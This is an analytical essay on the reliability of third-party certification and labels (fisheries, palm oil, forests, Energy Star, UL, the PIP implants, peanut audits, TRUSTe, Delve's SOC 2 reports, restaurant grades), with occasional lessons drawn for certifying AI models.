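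The MSC's scoring leaves certifiers plenty of room for judgement. Its assessments use 28 indicators, grouped under stock health, ecosystem effects and management quality. A fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on each indicator and average at least 80 in each group. It could pass with 60 on half the indicators in a group and 100 on the other half. For any score below 80, it must promise to reach 80 within five years, so the seal may partly cover improvements the fishery hasn't made yet.

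### Objections to certified fisheries

Outsiders who think a certifier has been too generous can file a formal objection. The MSC picks an independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, from its own list to rule on it. Objecting cost up to £15,000 until the MSC cut the maximum to £5,000 in August 2010, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010). Under the rules that Christian and colleagues describe, objectors could overturn a score only by showing that no reasonable certifier would have given it on the same evidence.

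Christian and colleagues reviewed all 19 objections filed in the first 15 years of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). The objections concerned 18 fisheries, all but one of which were certified. Those 17 made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of certified seafood by weight. The paper concludes that the MSC's principles are too lenient and that certifiers and adjudicators interpret them too generously.

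In the Pacific hake case, the adjudicator only had to decide whether the certifier had acted reasonably under MSC rules, whereas a back-check like those in Gujarat would have checked how many hake there were. The stock had declined sharply since the 1980s, yet managers set the 2008 catch limits at their highest level ever, and Canadian scientists took the unusual step of writing a minority report against them. A new stock assessment supported the scientists in 2009, while the certifier was still at work, but the certifier left it out. The adjudicator ruled that MSC procedure allowed this, and added that even the new assessment predicted a fall only to the minimum level the standard accepts. The fishery then received its seal.

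The successful objection, to Faroese mackerel, came from Marine Scotland, a government body whose country's fleet fishes the same stock. Campaign groups had fewer resources, and one withdrew its objection to a Danish mussel fishery because of the cost. Objections are probably more likely to catch undeserved certifications if some objectors lose money when a rival receives one.

The share of objections upheld, one of 19, doesn't measure the false-pass rate, because objectors chose the fisheries they considered worst and some of their objections may have been wrong. Staff of Greenpeace, Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, all of which had filed objections and lost, also co-wrote the paper.

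WholeFoods Magazine reported that the MSC sent the journal an official response. The MSC's own account of the objections procedure is much more favourable. By a later MSC count, outsiders had objected in 46 completed assessments. Four in five of these objections changed the assessment, although only two led to a fishery being refused certification. After talks over North Sea brown shrimp, for example, the fishery agreed to do more to protect habitats and reduce its catch of other species. These figures are evidence that objections have some effect, but the MSC did the counting, and a change could be anything from a new safeguard to a small correction in a score. The figures also fit the critics' complaint, since objections usually lead to extra conditions and very rarely to a refusal.

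A related dispute is about the standard itself. Froese and Proelss (2012) reported that 31% of certified stocks were overfished, meaning smaller than the size that yields the largest sustainable catch. Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, several of whom worked for the MSC, replied in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss* (2013) that this is not the internationally accepted definition. By their definition, a stock is usually overfished only below about half that size. A stock at 60% of that size is therefore overfished according to the critics, while the MSC calls it depleted and may certify it if it is recovering. Both sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the seal is misleading. Checking certifiers more closely would not settle this, because a certifier may have applied the standard correctly.

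### Auditors of palm-oil plantations

Accusations against the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) concern the auditors more directly. WWF, Unilever, palm-oil companies and others started the scheme in 2004. Growers choose and pay their certifiers, and Assurance Services International accredits these certifiers too.

In November 2015, two campaign groups, the Environmental Investigation Agency and Grassroots, published *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, an investigation of RSPO auditors in Malaysia and Indonesia. They described auditors who had missed the clearing of valuable forest and conflicts over communities' land, and accused some of helping companies hide violations. RSPO members voted that month to strengthen oversight, and the organisation created a task force to improve its audits. In 2019, the same groups concluded that the task force had mostly failed. By then, the RSPO had a permanent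 committee to improve audits.

The investigators went looking for bad audits, so their cases are little evidence of how common these are. They do show that accreditation and a code of rules had not prevented serious failures. One of the RSPO's toughest decisions also began outside the audit system. In 2016, it suspended the certificates of IOI, a large Malaysian producer, after an environmental research group complained about land clearing on IOI's Indonesian plantations. Unilever and Mars were among the customers that stopped buying from IOI, and the RSPO lifted the suspension within months, after IOI promised changes. Buyers were willing to punish a producer that lost its seal, but the system was worse at identifying which producers should lose it.

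### Rival forest labels

FSC soon had competition. The American Forest & Paper Association, the US forest industry's trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. In 1999, European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises national schemes, including SFI. PEFC-certified forests now cover considerably more land than FSC-certified ones, though some forests hold both certificates.

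Competition with FSC seems to have raised SFI's standards. SFI started as a code of conduct for the association's members, who reported their own compliance. It later introduced outside audits, and in 2007 it became fully independent of the association, with a board that gives environmental, social and economic interests equal numbers of seats, much like FSC's chambers. During those years, campaigners published unflattering comparisons of SFI with FSC, and large retailers paid attention. After protests at its stores, the American hardware chain Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would give preference to certified wood. Nobody can know how SFI would have developed without FSC, but an industry association had little other reason to give critics seats on the board. These changes made SFI more independent, but they do not prove that its loggers cut fewer trees.

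FSC, by contrast, loosened its rules on at least one point. Its early label stood for wood from certified forests. FSC later let manufacturers mix in uncertified wood, and since 2004 its "Mix" label has allowed material that a company has only screened to exclude the worst sources, such as illegal logging. Paper mills blend fibre from many forests, and there wasn't enough certified wood to supply them, so FSC might have made this change even without rivals. But a mill that couldn't meet FSC's original rule could get an industry-backed label instead, so FSC risked losing mills if it kept the rule.

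A rival label can also weaken a strict one by reducing demand for it. For years, the US Green Building Council's LEED rating, a seal for environmentally friendly buildings, gave its certified-wood credit only for FSC wood. In 2016, the council opened the credit to SFI and other schemes. FSC's rules stayed the same, but builders had less reason to pay for wood that met them.

In these cases, the effect of competition between labels depended on whether powerful buyers distinguished between them. SFI had to improve as long as retailers and campaigners treated it as inferior. Once a buyer accepts either label, producers tend to choose the cheaper one, as in the model of competing labels described earlier.

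The number of labels makes such distinctions harder. The Ecolabel Index, an online directory, lists more than 450 worldwide. In its September 2026 press release *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, the European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, puts the number in the European Union at 230 and says that almost half have very weak verification or none. The figure of 230 comes from the European Commission's work on green claims and is already a few years old.

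### Choosing good producers and changing them

Suppose that some forests lose 1% of their trees each year and others lose 3%. The owners of the 1% forests all get a seal, the other owners don't, and nobody changes how they manage their forests. A shopper who looks for the seal will get wood from better-run forests, so the seal is informative even though certification has not reduced tree loss. Comparing certified with uncertified forests would wrongly suggest that certification cuts the annual loss by two percentage points.

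Most of the evidence on seafood is of this simple kind. *Eco-label conveys reliable information on fish stock health to seafood consumers* (2012), by Gutiérrez and colleagues, many of them connected to the MSC, reported that 74% of certified fisheries had stocks above the size that yields the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44% of uncertified ones. If these figures are right, the label helps shoppers choose fish from healthier stocks, despite Froese and Proelss's objections about the remaining quarter. The comparison doesn't show that certification made the stocks healthier, because fisheries already in good condition can pass more easily.

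To measure the effect of certification, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, matched FSC-certified forest areas in Mexico with uncertified areas that had similar land, logging permits and economic conditions. They compared how deforestation changed over time in each group, so that lasting differences between the groups would not distort the result. They detected no effect of certification on deforestation.

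This doesn't prove that the effect was zero. Mexican communities that seek certification usually want to keep logging their forests, so they already have a reason not to clear the land for farming, and there may have been little deforestation left to prevent. FSC's rules also cover things that a measure of tree cover would miss, such as how loggers treat streams and workers. Still, the best available study doesn't support a buyer's assumption that FSC wood from Mexico has helped to stop deforestation.

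The evidence on palm oil is more mixed. Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, used similar methods and estimated that RSPO certification cut the yearly loss of forest on certified plantations by a third, from 9.8% to 6.6%. But companies had mostly certified plantations with little forest left to protect. By 2015, certified areas contained less than 1% of the forest remaining on Indonesian palm-oil plantations. The study also found no effect on fires or on forest loss on peat, which stores a lot of carbon.

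DeFries and colleagues (2017) found similarly mixed results when they reviewed 24 of the more rigorous studies of certified tropical crops such as coffee and bananas. Certified farms did better on 34% of the outcomes measured, worse on 8% and about the same on 58%. Not all the outcomes were environmental, and some mattered much more than others, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

A voluntary seal can go mostly to the producers who needed to change least, because certification costs them the least. Careless producers change only if buyers will pay enough extra for certified goods, or if they run out of customers who don't care. A voluntary AI certificate would have the same limitation. It could help a hospital find a careful developer without making careless developers' models safer.

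### Fifteen fake products with Energy Star labels

Since 1992, the US government's Energy Star label has marked appliances and other products that use less energy than most. For most of its first two decades, the label relied on self-declaration. Manufacturers reported that they had tested their own products, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Energy added the products to a list.

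Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star programme by inventing four companies, with websites and rented mailboxes, and applying for labels for 20 products that did not exist (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). The programme approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a room air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and flypaper stuck to it. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It queried a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any rival, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

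Only four of the 20 products required independent verification by a third party. The difference is clear even in such a small sample:

| Requirement | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No outside verification (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

A rule that requires an outside test is of little use if nobody checks with the tester. The programme rejected a ventilating fan because officials contacted the testing organisation named in the application, which had never seen the fan. The air cleaner was also supposed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials only asked the applicant whether it did.

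The investigation was a rare direct test for false passes in certification. It covered only applicants who lied outright and supplied figures that looked good on paper. GAO did not examine the checks that officials said they made after products went on sale. It noted that competitors had exposed some real cases, including refrigerators made by LG.

The EPA and the Department of Energy were already planning more outside testing when the report appeared. Since 2011, every product has had to pass a test in an EPA-recognised laboratory and a review by a certifier to carry the Energy Star label. Manufacturers may still use their own laboratories if someone supervises the tests, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

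Certifiers also retest a sample of products every year at the manufacturers' expense. At least half of the sample is random. The rest includes popular models, models that have failed before and models that a competitor has challenged, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *ENERGY STAR Program*. In some product categories, certifiers must test at least 10% of all models each year, according to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*.

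In 2023, certifiers retested 1,218 ENERGY STAR product models and the programme disqualified 74. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* presents this as a compliance rate of 94%, but the rate is approximate because some of the 74 had failed their tests in an earlier year (EPA, 2024). Light bulbs failed so often over the years that EPA put their manufacturers under closer supervision.

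Outside testing very probably reduced false passes, because an invented product can't be sent to a laboratory. But we can't calculate the size of the reduction by comparing the 15 fakes with the 94%, because they measure different things. The fakes tested how often a bad application succeeded, while the 94% is the share of labelled products that comply. If 94% of the products submitted under the old system had met the standard, then 94% of labelled products would have complied even if officials had approved everything.

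Another weakness of the retests is that the certifiers that approve products also run them, whereas in Gujarat the back-checks were done by colleges that did not compete for the work. One Energy Star certifier, the Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute, is the trade association of the manufacturers it certifies. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reported that products the institute certified had a compliance rate of 97.2% in 2012, four percentage points above the programme's average. The institute called this proof of its integrity, but the higher rate could equally result from better products or gentler retests. The Department of Energy pays for some tests of its own on products it has reason to suspect, and these are a better safeguard.

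According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA has not updated any Energy Star requirements since early 2025, when reports emerged that it planned to end the programme. The programme normally reviews a category's requirements once about half of the products sold qualify, or about 35% for longer-lasting appliances. The Department of Energy is due to finish taking over by July 2027. As ordinary products become more efficient, more of them will qualify under the old requirements, and the label will help buyers less and less even if every test is accurate.

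### The EU's restrictions on labels

Since 27 September 2026, companies in the European Union may show consumers a sustainability label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) requires such a scheme to have public requirements, which its owner must develop in consultation with experts and other interested parties. The scheme must be open to any company willing and able to comply, and must be able to withdraw the label from those that stop complying. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company, must monitor compliance.

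The same directive bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" from companies that cannot demonstrate excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product is climate neutral because its maker paid to cut emissions elsewhere. Companies that make promises about their future environmental performance need a detailed plan, and an independent expert must check their progress regularly.

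These rules should get rid of badges that companies award themselves, but they do much less about other problems with environmental labels. A producer can still choose and pay its certifier, and nothing in the definition requires certifiers to publish refusals. The scheme's owner has to consult critics but doesn't have to give them a vote, and the rules set no minimum level of strictness. A company may even own the label it displays, according to *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. A supermarket could therefore write an easy standard, hire an independent certifier to check its products honestly, and use the label legally.

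The exemption for public authorities is also generous. If a European government had run Energy Star the way the United States did before 2011, its label would have qualified without outside testing.

The directive covers only what companies tell consumers, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), so labels that businesses show only to one another fall outside it unless national law goes further. Each member state also has to write the rules into its own law. *EU Commission Pushes for Transposition of the EmpCo Directive on Environmental Claims* (Sandrin-Deforge, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission began legal proceedings against 20 of the 27 member states for missing the March deadline.

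A companion law, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by requiring companies to get outside verification of specific environmental claims before using them. The Commission proposed it in March 2023. National governments wanted to soften it, and a 2024 paper from the Council of the EU exempted four types of claim from prior verification. In June 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations collapsed. Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that only half of the EU's two-part plan survived.

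Without the companion law, authorities will mostly have to challenge false claims after the products are on sale. The proposal would also have required new private labels to show, before use, that they added something to the existing ones. Without that requirement, anyone who can meet the definition of a certification scheme can add another label to the existing 230.

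## Product safety and security certificates that held or failed

Forest and fishery labels mostly concern harm to distant places, but an unsafe electrical product can burn down the buyer's own house, and an insurer may have to pay for the damage. American fire insurers therefore had good reason to finance a certifier.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893, insurers sent the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' money, he opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers wanted accurate results because they would have to pay claims for fires caused by products the laboratory wrongly passed. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidies, so UL, like most other certifiers, now depends for income on the companies whose products it tests. Its testing business has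 been listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024.

A manufacturer that wants the UL mark sends in samples, which engineers test against a published standard. If the samples pass, UL records the parts and construction of the approved product. Inspectors then visit the factory without warning, typically several times a year, and compare products on the production line with that record. They can also take products away for more tests. A manufacturer that passed with a good sample and then switched to a cheaper part would risk discovery at the next visit. UL also controls who may print its labels and works with customs officers to seize counterfeits.

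Little direct evidence shows how well safety certification works. House fires in the United States have become rarer since UL began, but wiring rules, circuit breakers and smoke alarms have also improved. Electrical inspectors and workplace regulators require certified equipment, which suggests that they trust it. But a requirement to hold a seal creates demand for it even if the seal reveals little, as in Lizzeri's model.

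In 2016, UL tested 400 counterfeit Apple phone chargers, and all but three failed basic safety tests. This is a good reason to police the UL mark, since a buyer who trusts a forged one can get a dangerous product. The results are weaker evidence of how often products with a genuine mark are unsafe, and UL has an interest in the answer to that question.

At least one client deceived UL on a large scale. In 1980, the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had cheated to get UL's approval. UL's factory visits had not exposed the cheating, which the new owner revealed after taking over the company's records and staff. A New Jersey court later found that the company had knowingly sold breakers with labels indicating that they had been tested to UL's standards when they had not.

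### PIP breast implants

Some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in Europe, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a government has designated to assess medical devices. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved the implants' design documents and PIP's quality system.

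TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants or PIP's business records. PIP's documents described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel, and employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. French health inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, found the industrial gel and took the implants off the market. PIP was already failing financially and soon went into liquidation. Its founder went to prison, but little money was left for the patients, so many of them sued TÜV.

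One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Someone could have compared how much approved silicone PIP bought with how many implants it sold, much as the kosher agency described earlier compared butchers' purchases with their sales. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also ruled that when a certifier that failed in its duties had to compensate patients was a matter for national law.

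National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a court in Toulon found against TÜV in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. The Toulon court had meanwhile ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 other women €3,000 each in provisional compensation, or €60 million in total. In May 2021, 11 years after the inspectors found the gel, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent, and litigation continued.

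### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut paste and other ingredients to hundreds of food companies. Some of its customers, including Kellogg, wanted an outside audit of its factory in Blakely, Georgia. Peanut Corporation hired AIB International, which rated the factory "superior" in March 2008.

Peanut Corporation knew when the auditor was coming. The New York Times reported that he specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could readily carry salmonella. He could therefore give a false pass without being corrupt. The company's own tests had repeatedly found salmonella, but it had shipped products anyway.

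In January 2009, health officials in Minnesota traced a salmonella outbreak to the company's peanut butter. It made 714 people ill, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and nine died. Federal inspectors found mould, cockroaches and a leaking roof at the Blakely plant. Nestlé's own inspectors had seen poor hygiene at the company's factories years earlier, and Nestlé had refused to buy from it. Unlike AIB's inspectors, they worked for a buyer that would have suffered from a mistake.

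Peanut Corporation went bankrupt, and its insurer provided $12 million for victims. Kellogg estimated its losses at about $70 million. A court sentenced Peanut Corporation's chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison in 2015, but prosecutors did not charge the auditor.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

Starting in 1997, TRUSTe sold a seal to websites that met its privacy requirements. It mainly checked whether a site published a privacy policy and followed it, and it relied heavily on the site operator's own statements. Many visitors probably took the seal to mean the site was trustworthy in general.

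Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared websites that had the TRUSTe seal with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spyware, spam and similar problems. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others, so visitors had less reason to trust a site with the seal than one without it.

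Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as other sites to hold the seal. A high false-pass rate alone cannot produce this result, since at worst it makes a seal uninformative. Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, because disreputable sites gain more from the credibility a seal gives them and lax requirements let them in. By contrast, sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival with stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

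SiteAdvisor tested mostly for problems that TRUSTe's seal did not cover, so the finding does not prove that the certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every client each year, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 to settle the case, or about $200 per skipped review. A certifier that saved more than $200 on each review would still have made money after paying the settlement.

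### Delve and the identical reports

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain security credentials. The most important is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects customers' data. A Type II report also covers whether those protections worked over a period. SOC 2 reports are not formally certificates, but corporate buyers demand them and then rarely investigate further, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). Chio runs a company that sells an alternative way to assess suppliers.

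DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company supplied made-up evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and drafted the auditors' conclusions itself. The anonymous author, who worked for a Delve client and compared notes with other clients, also alleged that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had gone through one of two audit firms, which approved whatever they received. Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*, dates the post to 18 March 2026.

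The post drew on a leaked spreadsheet that led to hundreds of clients' reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis found nearly identical standard text, with the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports contained the same auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

Some repetition is innocent, because professional standards prescribe much of the wording of an auditor's opinion. Identical mistakes suggest copying, but an auditor could copy text and still examine each client. The most serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before the evidence existed. If that is true, the reports are not evidence of whether the clients' security was good. DeepDelver also recalls hearing from Delve that none of its clients had ever failed an audit, which would make a pass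 uninformative.

Low prices were a warning sign. DeepDelver describes a quote that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, with a second security certification and 200 hours of attempted hacking included. Gujarat's pollution auditors also charged less than a proper audit would have cost. Clients had reasons not to ask questions. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

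Delve denies the allegations. It told customers and the press that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports, and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blames a cyberattack and a smear campaign that took material out of context. He also accuses the attacker of stealing Delve's "audit tracking spreadsheet", which suggests that the spreadsheet was genuine. He concedes that Delve grew too fast and fell short of its own standards. Without admitting fraud, Delve offered customers free repeat audits, dropped some audit firms and stopped all automation that interacted with audits.

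Investors and customers reacted before there was a verdict on the allegations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". Another investor, Insight Partners, briefly took down its article about the investment, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, and its article treats the allegations as fact. For *Doomsday for Delve*, Gazetteer SF contacted 11 clients named in the post. Only a handful replied, and none of them defended Delve.

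WeMoral reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on 21 April. It appears to be the suit described in *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, which was filed in the same court on the same day for people whose data was stolen from Mercor, an AI recruiting company. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) traces the breach to malware that an intruder had put into LiteLLM, a widely used software tool. ComplianceHub's *Five lawsuits Mercor data breach litigation breakdown* describes an earlier suit against Mercor alone. To win damages from Delve, plaintiffs would probably have to show that honest audits would have prevented the breach, which is difficult because well-audited companies also get hacked. In late May, Chio still described the claims against Delve as unproven.

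The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, had reason to worry before the leak became public. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) reported accountants' warnings that vendors' promises of quick, cheap reports threatened the reports' credibility. In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) explained how software vendors can compromise an auditor's independence, for instance by setting the auditor's fee and deadlines or sending it most of its clients.

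The last of these is especially dangerous because if a single vendor refers all of an auditor's 200 clients and can send them elsewhere, the auditor in effect has one client. In the earlier model, where clients threaten to leave, such an auditor stays honest only if dishonesty is certain to be detected.

The AICPA also changed how accountants review one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now compare about five reports. If the reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the work does not meet professional standards. The guidance does not name Delve, but it should make copied reports much easier to catch, since each one can look normal on its own.

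Peer review has other gaps. Audit firms usually choose and pay their own reviewers. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. It also cites an AICPA notice promising action against members if an investigation finds they broke the rules. Finding problems may also achieve little if nobody acts on them. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, recalls the accounting firm BF Borgers, where inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of 30 audits. The firm faced only minor consequences for years, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings.

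### What scandals can and cannot show

The PIP case shows that a manufacturer can deceive a certifier for years if it knows when the certifier will visit. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other manufacturers did the same or how many honest ones TÜV approved. The leaked Delve reports cover hundreds of companies, but all were clients of one vendor, so the leak reveals little about other SOC 2 reports.

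Counting scandals can make the worse certifier look better. Suppose two certifiers each issue 1,000 certificates. The first grants 200 false passes, of which 1% become public, and the second grants 20, of which 20% become public. The first will have two scandals and the second four, though the first granted ten times as many false passes.

The certification scandals that come to light are unrepresentative because some failures are easier to detect than others. Health officials could match the bacteria in patients with the bacteria in peanut butter, and surgeons could see ruptured implants. A badly audited password policy causes no illness or injury that would expose it, and a customer whose data leaks may never learn which supplier was at fault. The Delve allegations surfaced because someone leaked a spreadsheet. A shortage of scandals about AI certificates would therefore be weak evidence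 that the certificates are reliable.

Client payment alone can't explain the four failures. The certified companies all paid for their own certification, directly or through a vendor, but so do the clients of UL and the kosher agencies. A more promising explanation is that TÜV and AIB announced their visits, while UL does not. Five cases chosen for their fame can't settle the question, and the Gujarat trial is much better evidence that independent, unannounced checks matter.

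### Liability, insurance and surprise inspection

A certifier has more to lose from passing an unsafe product if it has to compensate victims. American courts have been fairly open to claims against certifiers when someone suffers physical injury. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court allowed a negligence claim against UL after a fire extinguisher it had listed exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. Both rulings let the cases continue without deciding whether the certifier had been negligent.

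People who lose money have a harder time holding a certifier liable. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender they had no contract with, although they could still be liable for fraud. The judges feared that one careless mistake could expose an auditor to unlimited claims from strangers. Courts in other states have since taken different positions. A business that buys a faulty AI model because of its certificate would more often resemble the lender than the man with the fire extinguisher.

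The size of the payment also matters. Suppose a false pass has a 5% chance of being exposed, and courts hold the certifier liable in half of the exposed cases. A €60 million award, like the one in Toulon, then adds €1.5 million to the expected cost of a false pass, far more than certifiers earn from most audits. At the same odds, a penalty of $200 per skipped review adds only $5. Large awards can therefore make up for a low chance of detection if the certifier can pay them and expects the law to apply. A later section covers proposals to give some AI assessors immunity, which would remove much of this pressure.

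But liability depends on what the law requires of a certifier. TÜV could argue that the rules required only announced visits and a review of documents. A certifier that fears lawsuits may protect itself by following every required step, even useless ones, or by narrowing the scope of its certificate.

Insurers can act before anyone sues, by charging more for uncertified products or refusing to cover them. This works best when losses are frequent. An insurer that covers 10,000 buildings will quickly notice if one type of wiring causes 100 fires a year and another causes 50. If a disaster happens once in every 100,000 policy-years, the same insurer will wait ten years, on average, to see one, and will learn very little about which certifier to trust. This is a serious problem for the insurer-backed AI standards described later, at least where they cover rare catastrophes.

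Insurers can also limit what they cover. PIP's liability policy covered only harm that occurred in France, so women treated elsewhere could not rely on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law did not prevent this restriction. In the peanut case, the insurer paid for some of the damage, but there is little sign that it had pushed the factory to improve hygiene.

Surprise inspection has the best supporting evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection, relative to similar workplaces it had not selected. The study compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from surprise.

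Inspectors also need the skill and authority to examine the right thing. An auditor who doesn't test peanuts for salmonella will miss it, even if an unannounced visit reveals cockroaches. Someone must then be willing to act on the results, as the BF Borgers case shows. Liability and insurance help by giving certifiers and large customers a financial reason to take bad results seriously.

After the PIP scandal, the European Union required notified bodies that certify manufacturers' quality systems to make surprise visits to those manufacturers. The current rules require at least one visit every five years, during which the notified body must test samples of the product or check how the factory makes it. PIP used industrial gel for about nine years, so the minimum would have guaranteed only one or two visits before the French inspectors came.

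## How non-experts read seals

Most people glance at a seal and conclude that someone competent has checked the product. Whether they are right depends on things the seal rarely shows, such as what the certifier examined and how many products it rejects. A shopper who sees a safety mark on a kettle, for example, doesn't know whether inspectors visit the factory unannounced.

Researchers study how people interpret seals by tracking what they buy, surveying them, or having them use a product with or without a seal. Sales figures show what people bought, but not what they thought the seal meant. Surveys can show what people think a seal means, but the products in them are often imaginary.

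### Letters in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing cards with an A, B or C for hygiene, and most of its cities soon made restaurants display them. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results in the window.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection, tax and hospital records to study the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

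The last figure became famous, and officials elsewhere cited it when they introduced their own grades, but it has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Some of the improvement in Los Angeles came from the end of that outbreak. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

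Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness did fall in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but an improvement that also occurred in places without cards is weak evidence that the cards caused it. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. The Los Angeles evidence therefore supports the claim that customers acted on the letter grades, but not the claim that the grades kept them healthier.

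Customers can respond to a letter grade that gives them almost no information. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, analysed over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions. In San Diego, all but eight of 8,941 graded restaurants had an A. An A required a score of at least 90, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, while only two scored 89. Inspectors had discretion over how many points to deduct, and one admitted to usually giving a warning at 89 instead of a B, though some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to reach 90.

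San Diego's numerical restaurant inspection scores were more useful than its letter grades. A restaurant that scored below 95 had a 47% chance of scoring 95 or more at the next inspection, compared with 80% for a restaurant that had scored that high. Customers who saw only an A could not tell these restaurants apart.

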